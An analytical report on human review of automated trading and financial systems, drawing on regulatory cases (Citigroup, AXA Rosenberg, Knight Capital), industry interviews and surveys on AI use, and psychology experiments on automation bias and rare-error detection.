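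A second hard block would also have prevented the accident. It rejected any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but in London Citigroup applied it only to orders sent straight to an exchange, not to those sent through an algorithm. Within eleven days of the accident, Citigroup had added both blocks and cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

A $4 billion limit still allows the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a trader who wanted to sell $500,000 of shares typed 500,000 in the quantity box, the basket would be worth about $3.8 billion and would pass. Unless a limit on single orders caught the error, the trader would again have only soft blocks and a confirmation window as warnings.

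For orders that reached the market, Citigroup's trading system also had a control that suspended sales of any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. The bank had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days after the accident.

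The desk that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on planned leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket. The covering desk usually monitored outside clients' orders. Within six seconds of the basket's arrival, it received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, and passed none of them on. Its staff instead phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why European shares were falling, although the alerts on their own screen showed the cause.

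The other team monitored for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 main suspension alerts, so the team saw only eight and mistook a very large problem for a small one. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader who had started the sales also stopped them. At 9:07, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader opened a separate risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. Instead of an exposure of about $1.1 billion that would gain from a rise in share prices, the screen showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction, growing quickly and concentrated in Europe. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

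This was the same trader who had accepted a total of $196 billion eleven minutes earlier. The notices do not explain why the trader accepted it. One likely reason is that the trader had already checked the value and found the expected number, so the later windows seemed like a formality. There is also some evidence that habit played a part. After a smaller incident on the desk in November 2020, a trader who had closed a warning in the same system said that traders often received it because of market data problems. The bank's auditors also found that year that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

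### AXA Rosenberg and a missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg's error was also a confusion of units, but it lasted more than two years, while neither of the earlier errors lasted an hour. The firm managed money for institutions with a computer model that chose portfolios largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated how attractive each company's shares were, another estimated their risks, and a third, the Optimizer, weighed attractiveness against risk and recommended a portfolio. In the fund's pipeline, the first two parts would belong to the forecast stage and the Optimizer to the position stage.

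In April 2007, the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) confirms that the error was a mismatch of scale between the model and the Optimizer. Some components of the risk model sent their results as decimals and others as percentages. The Optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals, but the programmers' code left out that step.

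If one component sends a 5% risk as 0.05 and another reads that figure as a percentage, the second component uses a risk of 0.05%, a hundredth of the true value. This error affected common factor risks, which are risks shared by many shares, such as a slump in a single industry. With those risks close to zero, the Optimizer's calculation included almost no penalty for putting too much of a portfolio into one industry.

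This error was easier to spot at some points in the pipeline than at others. At the hand-off between the two parts, a competent person comparing the columns would probably have seen that some risks were a hundred times too small. The finished portfolios did not look absurd, because they held real companies in reasonable amounts. They held too much in certain industries, but a portfolio manager can choose to do that deliberately. The same was true of the $0.40 share price.

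Few people had a chance to look at the hand-off, because only a small group of long-serving employees had full access to the code. Nobody independent checked the two programmers' work, and the firm's pre-launch simulations did not reveal the fault. Clients noticed the effects and complained that their portfolios were too exposed to particular industries, so a team in London began testing the model.

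An employee found the error in June 2009 while working on the next version of the risk model. He compared its results with those of the existing version and could not explain the differences. He wanted to fix the error immediately, but according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg stopped him. Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, had written the original model. He told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it in place until the new version was ready.

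The firm's written policy required any breakdown in risk controls that cost $25,000 or more to be reported to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. This one cost clients about $217 million, across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios. But the chief executive learned of it only in late November 2009, when an employee "felt compelled to inform" him, and clients learned of it in April 2010. Staff had already corrected the model between September and early November, after a delay of three to four months in which some clients kept losing money.

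The firm came closer to ruin than Citigroup did. Stempel (2011) reported in *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* that the firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients withdrew their money after the error. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the error and how much to its concealment. The SEC fined Rosenberg $2.5 million and barred him from the industry.

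In this case, a competent person caught the error, understood it fully and proposed the right fix, but had no authority to make it. This suggests that a person's ability to catch errors is not enough to make a pipeline safe.

### An $81 trillion credit with a second pair of eyes

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee entered the amount, and the official responsible for checking the transaction before it went through approved it. A third employee found the error an hour and a half after the bank processed the transaction, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. The *Financial Times* first reported the error, and Reuters summarised the story in *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025).

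The error began when a sanctions filter held up a set of small payments for a Citigroup client in Brazil. According to a newspaper account relayed in Newser's *Citigroup Accidentally Transfers $81T to Client*, staff cleared the payments but had to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that they rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee entering the payments forgot to delete.

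No trading algorithm was involved, but the second official was a human in the loop in the strict sense. The sum was nearly 290 billion times too large, an error that a reviewer should reject on sight. The reports do not explain how the official missed it, so it's unclear whether the amount was prominent on the official's screen.

The third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* reports Citigroup's position that a payment of this size could not have left the bank anyway. This is plausible, and no money left, but nobody outside the bank has tested the claim.

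### Who made the errors, and who found them

The table puts the four cases side by side.

| Case | Who or what made the error | Who could have seen it | What finally stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A technician missed a server, and old code then repeated the orders | Staff who received 97 emails, and managers at the monitoring screen | Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes |
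| Citigroup basket, 2022 | A trader typed a value in the quantity box | The trader, in two windows, and two monitoring teams | The trader saw a wrong position on another screen and cancelled after 14 minutes |
| AXA Rosenberg, 2007–2009 | Two programmers left out a conversion, and the model then repeated the error | Anyone who checked the code, and clients who saw the effects | An employee compared two versions after 26 months, and the firm fixed the fault three to four months later |
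| Citigroup credit, 2024 | An employee left zeros in the amount field | The official who approved it | A third employee saw odd account balances after 90 minutes |

People made by far the two largest of the four errors, both in dollars and as multiples of the intended amount. One person typed the Citigroup basket, and another entered the $81 trillion. The two software failures also began with human mistakes, when a technician skipped a server and two programmers forgot a conversion. These cases contradict the argument, sometimes made for human checks, that only machines make gross errors.

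These cases better support the earlier point that software repeats its errors, while people seldom do. The trader made one mistake in one basket, and the payments employee made one in one entry. Knight's router repeated its error millions of times in 45 minutes, and the error in AXA Rosenberg's model affected hundreds of portfolios for two years.

Citigroup is a third example of repetition. In January 2021, its staff asked to remove a check in one system that duplicated a check in another. Because of a software bug, removing it also switched off the control that catches duplicate orders. In May, the system sent about 600 orders a second in one stock to an exchange, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. None of the bank's monitoring teams noticed, because the bug had also disabled the control that would have notified them. The exchange detected the problem, and an IT team cancelled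 the parent order by 2:45 p.m., after the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The incident fits Perrow's worry that safeguards interact in ways nobody planned, although the trouble started when the bank removed a safeguard rather than added one.

In both Citigroup cases, a person at a review point approved an absurd amount, which is evidence against the belief that a competent person will reject a gross error on sight. In the 2022 case, the trader saw the $196 billion figure in a small window with little else in it. Citigroup's automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%, without anyone having to notice the error. The part they missed was still hundreds of times larger than the basket the trader wanted.

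In three of the four cases, people found the error while looking at something other than the faulty entry. The trader saw the bank's total position, the third Citigroup employee saw account balances, and the AXA Rosenberg employee saw the output of a different model. Two of them were busy with another task. Even at Knight, the managers who noticed were looking at positions rather than orders. This agrees with the railway-signalling experiment, where two different methods did better than one method used twice. Someone who approves an entry on the screen where a colleague typed it sees the same information, including the misleading fields.

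Figures from a separate source often come too late to prevent an accident. Positions and balances only go wrong after the trade or the credit has gone through, so people who watch them can only shorten the accident. Comparing two versions of a model can reveal an error before any trade is made. AXA Rosenberg could have made a similar comparison in April 2007, before it used the new risk model to choose any portfolios.

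### Why these cases give no error rate

Published cases tend to show errors being discovered late, partly because of how cases become public. An error that a reviewer rejects early leads to no loss, investigation or published notice, so the published cases include only errors that got past any early checks. The same pattern would appear even if early reviewers caught nearly everything.

In the cost condition for a check, the cases in this section help to estimate L, the loss from an uncaught error, but they give neither p, the chance of an error, nor d, the share of errors that a check catches. For example, reviewers at one bank might stop 999 of 1,000 gross errors in ten years, while reviewers at another stop one of two. Each bank would have one accident, followed by a regulator's report about a reviewer who approved something absurd. Nobody could tell from the two reports that reviewers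 caught 99.9% of the errors at the first bank and 50% at the second.

According to the *Financial Times* report, an internal Citigroup document listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. The Greek news site Euro2day explains in *Citi* that a near miss means the bank processed the wrong amount but got the money back. The count therefore excludes errors that someone stopped before processing. It also comes without a total number of payments for comparison, and Citigroup declined to comment on it.

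The smaller accidents in Citigroup's trading business are public for a similar reason. The Prudential Regulation Authority described them in 2024 to show that the bank had had warnings before the much bigger accident with the $444 billion basket in 2022. In May 2018, a client wanted to move its shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, so they split it in two and sent the first part again. By the time they noticed the rejected sale, the auction was over. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. This closely matches the danger described earlier, that a limit can stop one half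 of a pair of trades.

Regulators also choose what to investigate, and they look for breaches of rules, so they are likely to find missing controls. Their reports don't cover firms that lacked the same controls but had no accident. Citigroup's London desk worked without a hard block on whole baskets for nine years after New York had introduced one, and apparently nothing as bad happened in that time. A firm that inspected the desk in 2021 could have found that the block was missing, but it could not have learned from the accident record how urgently the desk needed one.

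The published facts come from settlements. Knight and AXA Rosenberg consented to the SEC's orders without admitting or denying most of the findings. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA (2024) findings and received a 30% discount on its fine. The times, amounts and computer logs are probably reliable, because the firms had good reason to correct any errors. The explanations of people's actions are less certain, because no court heard testimony from the trader or the technicians.

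The cases are stronger evidence against claims that something never happens. One trader confirming $196 billion refutes the claim that a competent person always rejects a gross error. The cases are weaker evidence about what would have happened under a different arrangement, especially one that adds another person. The SEC judged that a check by a second technician could have found the server that Knight missed. That is possible, but a second official also checked at Citigroup and did not stop the error.

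## What trading firms do and the reasons they give

Regulators' reports describe trading firms when something has gone badly wrong. Interviews, site visits and internal error logs cover more ordinary days, including those when people caught a mistake or shut down a system before it did harm. Most of this evidence depends on what firms choose to show, so it may make them look more careful than they are.

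### A firm that stopped because it could not watch

Between 2017 and 2020, Min, Borch and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly with people at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. They found that standard precautions include testing a strategy thoroughly on past data, gradually increasing the amount it trades, and keeping a kill switch. Min and Borch also cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that high-frequency trading firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange and check it against the slower official feed.

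One firm, Tyler Capital, gave the researchers unusual access. They interviewed 18 of its roughly 50 staff, visited its London office three times and read 324 pages of internal documents. Tyler trades its own money, mainly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Since 2014 it has relied entirely on machine learning, so software rather than people works out its trading strategies from data.

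In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut two cables under the Atlantic. Tyler's network provider ran them far apart so that one could take over if the other failed, but they shared a weakness, as two checks do when they miss the same error.

Tyler's trading software ran on a server near the exchange's computers in Illinois, so it kept trading normally when staff in London lost the fast connection they used to follow its orders. The staff received an automatic alert, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He worked with Tyler's engineers, the network provider and the exchange to establish the cause and the likely effect on the business. Meanwhile, he switched to a slower, manual monitoring tool from the exchange. He judged this inadequate for supervising the software and activated the kill switch. The response took just under 30 minutes.

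The connection returned about twelve hours later. Staff then checked the whole system, reconciled every order with extra care, and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. Afterwards they reviewed the cause and their response.

Firms routinely use a kill switch when losses mount, but Tyler stopped trading without such losses. Under the cost condition for a check, this was a false stop, because the software was working and the firm gave up whatever it would have earned. Tyler accepted that cost to avoid the small chance of a fault that nobody could see. This decision is better evidence of how much a firm values human monitoring than an interview with its managers would be.

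Min and Borch use the incident to illustrate five traits that the researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute to high-reliability organisations. Each trait contrasts with failures described in the previous section.

| Trait | Tyler in 2017 | A contrasting case |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff treated the loss of monitoring as an incident, although trading was unaffected | Knight's staff generally did not read 97 emails about a router error |
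| Reluctance to simplify | They treated the outage as more than a lost connection | A Citigroup team saw eight alerts and took a very large problem for a small one |
| Sensitivity to operations | They watched the network as well as the trading software | Nobody independent checked the code that linked AXA Rosenberg's risk model to its Optimizer |
| Commitment to resilience | They checked the system and reviewed their own response | After its 2011 accident, Knight did not check whether other systems had the same weakness |
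| Deference to expertise over rank | The head of trading led the response, and the machine-learning experts did not | AXA Rosenberg's chairman overruled the employee who had found the error |

The traits are so broad that almost any careful response would fit them. The last trait fits Tyler only loosely, because the head of trading had rank as well as expertise. A case where a junior employee stops the software against a manager's wishes would be a better test. The theory also came from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers, which have no competitors and lose no income when they pause.

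Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made 2.7 million in the half hour Tyler took to decide. Min and Borch concede that Tyler's response was slow. They expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure, but Knight took 45 minutes to react to one. They conclude that firms need automatic responses as well as fast human ones.

### A rehearsed catastrophe

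In autumn 2018, Tyler hired an American law firm to simulate a disaster and the investigation that would follow. Tyler's staff first had to invent a scenario, in which several failures made the software's strategies interact badly and build up large, aggressive positions. These positions set off a market panic while Tyler's usual monitoring was not working. In a mock litigation, the lawyers then questioned Tyler as a regulator would.

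The staff could not produce the disaster with all the controls in place. A senior software engineer told the researchers that the staff had to make the software break some of its own rules. The law firm concluded that the protections around the system were "extremely strong", and Tyler then formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures.

The staff had to loosen controls, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that no single fault they could think of would have been enough. But they could rehearse only failures they could imagine, and Knight's compliance reviews had a similar gap. Tyler was also paying the law firm that praised it.

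Min and Borch raise a similar doubt about their informants, who might have a "self-serving interest" in appearing reliable, especially after years of bad press for high-frequency trading. Tyler's managers let the researchers name the firm, possibly because they hoped to set a standard for the industry. The researchers compared accounts across teams and seniority levels, checked them against documents, and became convinced that the firm's commitment was genuine.

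Their method is a reasonable defence against a manager who exaggerates, but not against an error that everyone at the firm missed, because nobody could have mentioned it. Min and Borch think Tyler has probably gone further than most algorithmic trading firms, so its practices are closer to an upper limit than to an average. But they point out that the owners of many small trading firms risk their own capital, which gives them a strong reason to be careful.

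### What one firm's error log recorded

A firm's internal log can count the errors people caught, which published accidents leave out. Meghan Leaver worked at a medium-sized commodity trading company, where she kept seeing the same kinds of mistake and found that nobody was recording them. She built a reporting system and analysed the results in a doctoral thesis. *Human Factors in Financial Trading* (Leaver, 2017) applies methods from the study of human factors, which examines how people's abilities and working conditions lead to errors or prevent them. Aviation has long used these methods.

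The first analysis covered 1,000 incidents and found that about 1% of the firm's trades contained an error. The most common causes were slips and lapses, such as typing mistakes. The next most common were failures of situation awareness, such as someone not noticing what was happening around them, and failures of teamwork, such as poor coordination between desks.

A second analysis, of another 1,042 incidents, examined how people stop errors from doing harm. Traders averted 96% of them. Leaver describes traders as the "last-line of defence" and credits skills such as teamwork and situation awareness, the same areas in which lapses had caused many of the errors.

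If both figures hold for the same firm, 4% of the 1% do harm, or one trade in 2,500. A desk that makes 5,000 trades a day would have two harmful errors daily. These are rare estimates of p, the chance of an error, and d, the share people catch, but neither is quite the number a firm needs for its own cost condition. The 96% reflects the work of everyone on the trading floor, so a single reviewer would presumably catch less. Slips and lapses accounted for 52% of the errors, and people might catch software faults at a very different rate.

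The log is also biased because it contains only errors that somebody noticed and chose to report. Unnoticed errors don't lower the firm's catch rate or hurt its reputation. People may be more willing to report a mistake they caught than one that cost money, but they may also not bother to log a typing error they corrected in two seconds. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Another reason to doubt that the 96% would carry over to an automated pipeline is that software gives people much less to overhear. Leaver describes a trading floor as a large, noisy room in which people sit close together so that they can talk without leaving their desks. They overhear one another, watch what other desks are doing and interpret the noise.

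### Why firms say they keep people

Lloyd Blankfein, the former chief executive of Goldman Sachs, made the same comparison in an interview in May 2026. *Lloyd Blankfein just put his finger on why even Goldman Sachs is wary* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when he started, everyone on the trading floor could hear every mistake, and the room went quiet at the smallest slip. Now a piece of software "could go out and do 70,000 transactions" behind the scenes. He said AI worries him "because we don't have the ability to test whether it's right or not".

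This is the most direct statement of the first reason for keeping people, that software can make errors a firm can't test for. That reason supports slowing the software down more than it supports adding a reviewer, because if a firm can't test whether an output is right, the person approving it may not be able to tell either. A person can still reject a gross error without knowing the right answer.

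Blankfein's remedy was to do as Goldman used to, running an old system and its replacement side by side for years before switching over. "We had to run things 50 times and be perfect the last 49 times," he said. He probably didn't mean the number literally, since 49 clean runs prove little. A system that fails in 1% of runs would have a 61% chance of passing. Three years of daily runs without an error would be much stronger evidence, enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.4%.

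Running two systems also lets staff compare results each day, which is how an AXA Rosenberg employee found the missing conversion. But the method misses any fault that the new system inherits from the old one, and it is hard to apply to software that has no predecessor, such as an AI that proposes new trading ideas.

Bankers do not always act on the worry about testing. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 63% were willing to use a model whose workings they could not see if it performed better than one they could explain. The software companies SAS and Microsoft took part in the research. SAS has an interest in finding that banks need better controls, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate this figure.

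Legal responsibility is a second reason, and regulators state it more plainly than firms do. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu of the FCA, in a speech in October 2026, described good governance as including human oversight and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026) relays her colleague Dominic Holland's point that regulators write rules with individuals in mind and are used to questioning, directing and punishing them. Tyler's mock litigation tested whether a firm's people could explain what the software had done, which suggests that at least one firm takes this responsibility seriously.

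The need to have someone responsible gives a firm a reason to name a reviewer, and it gives that reviewer a reason to be careful. But a reviewer can be responsible without being good at spotting errors. A firm that cared only about the law could appoint someone who approves everything and still have a person to hold responsible.

Public trust is another reason for human checks. In December 2025, the American Bankers Association warned of a possible "737 Max moment", named after the Boeing airliner that had two fatal crashes involving an automated flight-control system. Lichtenberg describes the fear that banks will rely too heavily on automation and lose the public's confidence before safeguards are in place. Fund managers have a similar worry about clients, who can leave within months, as many of AXA Rosenberg's did. However, those clients left after people had hidden an error, and they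 were not reassured by having people in charge.

The last common argument is that people cope better with conditions that are new to the software. The Flash Crash of 2010 provides some support. Min and Borch cite evidence that human traders still on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange limited some of the turmoil that day, while many algorithms stopped trading. Tyler's head of trading likewise had to deal with an event his firm thought improbable.

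People can also respond to unusual conditions in ways that cause trouble later. Citigroup, for example, loosened a price control during the pandemic and left it loose for two years. A firm that keeps people for emergencies should probably decide in advance who will reverse the decisions they make.

### AI that proposes, and people who choose

Quantitative fund managers have recently given AI a large role in research, where a person has time to examine the output. Man Group, a London firm that manages about $254 billion, is one of the more open about it. Gregory Bond, its chief investment officer, told a Korean newspaper that AI agents in its systematic business work alongside researchers, "proposing hypotheses, writing code and running tests". Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could succeed, but gains may flow to capital and early adopters* adds that the firm also uses the AI model Claude to analyse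 securities and generate investment ideas. This frees its analysts to concentrate on modelling companies, selecting securities and constructing portfolios.

Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* reports that Man Group likens its research system, AlphaGPT, to a team of three, in which one agent proposes ideas, a second writes code to test them on the firm's data, and a third evaluates the results with statistical tests, risk checks and a check on whether the idea makes economic sense. The firm claims the system produced dozens of workable ideas in minutes. According to the article, in the most effective arrangements people still decide on validation, position sizes and how much capital a strategy receives.

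The first reviewer of an AI-generated idea at Man Group is therefore another AI. This may be unavoidable, since the system can produce 40 ideas in a morning. If a researcher needs two hours to examine each one properly, reviewing them all would take her two weeks.

Testing so many ideas also makes a good result weaker evidence that an idea works. If the system tests 100 worthless ideas, and each has a 5% chance of looking profitable on past data by luck, about five will pass. A researcher who sees only those five will find them impressive and none of them absurd. She can judge them properly only if she knows that the other 95 failed, so what the firm shows her matters more than how carefully she reads it. Statisticians have long known how to correct for the number of tests, and an automated evaluator could apply the correction, but a person judging by eye cannot.

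Firms advertise speed more than any other benefit. The hedge fund Balyasny claims that an AI agent cut one kind of economic analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. Republic World reports the claim from a case study published by OpenAI, which sells AI to businesses. Time spent checking the result reduces the saving, and there is no saving if checking takes as long as doing the work.

Large firms are more cautious about letting AI make trades. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that the three fund managers are using AI more in research and operations while warning of the dangers of depending on it. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide on trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a *Financial Times* report of November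 2026.

This is puzzling if read literally, because most professional trading is algorithmic and Tyler's machine-learning software has been choosing trades since 2014. The firms presumably mean the newer agents built on large language models, which can work through a task with little supervision. In that sense, a bank can truthfully say that AI does not decide its trades while older kinds of software decide thousands of them every day.

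### How much autonomy firms report

The same ambiguity affects surveys. In November 2024, the Bank of England reported that more than half of the AI uses in UK finance involved some automated decision-making. About 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that people were supposed to oversee critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% were fully autonomous. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which reports these figures, does not make clear whether the 24% is a share of all uses or only of those with automated decisions.

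The October 2026 edition of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Legal 500 reports that only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

The matching 2% figures are weak evidence that nothing changed in two years, because the earlier one counted uses of AI and the later one counts firms. The group of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed between the editions. The later figure rests on 105 complete responses, so 2% is about two firms, and one more would have raised it to 3%.

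Firms do not expect to give agents much more control soon. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or make similar high-impact decisions, even counting planned deployments. The respondents came from across financial services, so the question about executing trades may not have mattered much to many of them.

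Counting firms also hides differences in size. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of the systems that the survey classed as highly material, roughly those that matter most to the business. If one of those ten allowed an agent to trade freely, the percentage of firms that do so would hardly change, but the effect on the market could be considerable.

Outside suppliers provided 53% of these highly material systems. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood such third-party systems, according to 凤凰网, and for the most important ones 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the supplier. This fits Blankfein's complaint about testing. It also means the person who approves an AI's recommendation often works for a firm that does not fully understand how the AI produced it.

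Survey answers don't show how carefully a human reviewer checks each decision. A reviewer who clicks OK all day counts as a human making the decision, just as one who redoes every calculation does. Citigroup could have reported that a human made the decision even on the day its second official approved a credit of $81 trillion.

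## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

Experiments can measure how often a person who approves a machine's output catches its mistakes, because the experimenter knows where the mistakes are. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, mostly outside finance, and the results suggest that competent people don't always reject gross errors. But few of the experiments used errors as blatant as a $444 billion basket, so applying the results to trading requires some care.

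### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as Citigroup's trader did in 2022 after checking a field that showed −58,000,000. In an error of omission, a person misses a fault because no alarm sounded, as the bank's monitoring teams did in 2021 when a bug had silenced the alert on duplicate orders.

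The worry that monitoring a machine erodes the skill needed to monitor it goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer run the process by hand gradually lose their skill, but a breakdown demands more skill than normal operation because something unusual has gone wrong.

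Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Trading may have the same problem. A trader who used to split large orders by hand has a sense of how many shares of a stock can be traded in an hour without moving the price much, but one who has only watched an algorithm do it may not.

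Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

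A person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because the computer weighs more information than the person can, and does it faster. Bainbridge concluded that people can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. The case for having people review decisions for gross errors relies on this limited check.

Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies. The half-hour limit applies mainly to a human on the loop, such as the trader who watches the fund's execution algorithm all afternoon. The portfolio manager reads one target list each morning, so she doesn't have to stay alert for hours. Her difficulty is that the list almost never contains a gross error.

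### What rarity does to detection

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers attributed the increase to people giving up each search a little sooner after repeatedly answering "no" correctly.

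In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let half of their 20 young adult participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Each participant searched for tools in 1,400 pictures containing up to 18 objects. Without the key, participants missed 10% of tools when tools were common and 31% when they were rare. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they had often seen the tool and answered "no" out of habit.

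This suggests that a trading firm could take the simple precaution of holding approved orders for a minute so that the reviewer can withdraw an approval. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent less than three seconds per picture on average. The researchers doubted that hasty answers could explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

Rarity seems to matter in breast screening too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read all 100 in a single laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of cases had cancer,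 and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half did. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The researchers acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare the targets were. But the radiologists probably had, if anything, more reason to try hard when they thought a real patient was involved. The study is also closer to a trading desk than the others, since it tested experienced professionals at their normal pace in their own workplace. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained airport staff also miss rare targets.

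Gross errors in a pipeline may be rarer than any of these targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those 30 only 27% of the time.

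| What people searched for | Missed when more common | Missed when rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects (2005) | 7% (in half of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Tools, with no chance to correct an answer | 10% (in half) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Tools, with a chance to correct the last answer | 4% (in half) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Cancers on mammograms | 12% (in half of cases) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Illegal items in a baggage game | 8% (each in over 1% of searches) | 73% (each in under 0.15%) |

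The fund's illustrative rate of one gross error in 1,000 runs falls within the rarest range in the last row. If the reviewer caught 27% of gross errors instead of 90%, her check would prevent an average loss of $1,350 a run instead of $4,500, hardly more than the $1,100 it costs. Searching for a small object in a game is a different task from reading a table as a manager, so 27% is not an estimate of her detection rate. But a firm that measured her rate in a training session full of errors would probably overestimate it.

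### People and AI on the same task

Experiments that pair people with AI usually measure the average quality of their answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It found that whether the combination helps depends on the person's ability, the AI's ability and the type of task. That probably still holds, but the effect sizes are out of date because the AI was from before 2025.

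*AutoAnalysis* (2026) keeps this analysis up to date with software that screens new studies and adds those that qualify. Its latest run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

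A fund whose model forecasts better than its portfolio manager should therefore hesitate to let her adjust every forecast. The result applies much less to a reviewer whose job is to stop a rare disaster. Suppose her adjustments cost the fund $1,000 a run, but she also catches 90% of gross errors that occur once in 1,000 runs and cost $5 million each. On average, she saves the fund a net $3,500 a run. Yet an experiment covering 100 of her decisions would have a 90% chance of including no gross error, and would then measure only the $1,000 losses.

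A randomised trial at Yale, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), seems to support taking people out of the loop altogether. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, either with one of 13 language models or in a control group without AI. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

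On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people improved on them. The strongest models scored above 6 alone, but people using them still averaged about 4.35. Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the output of the best models.

However, the trial did not test review, because participants used a chatbot to produce their own answers and were never given a finished answer graded 6 out of 7 to approve or correct. They may have lowered the quality by asking the chatbot worse questions than the researcher did, rather than by spoiling good answers. It is still striking that they missed out on money, since a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay from $15 to $30, and submitting a top model's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus.

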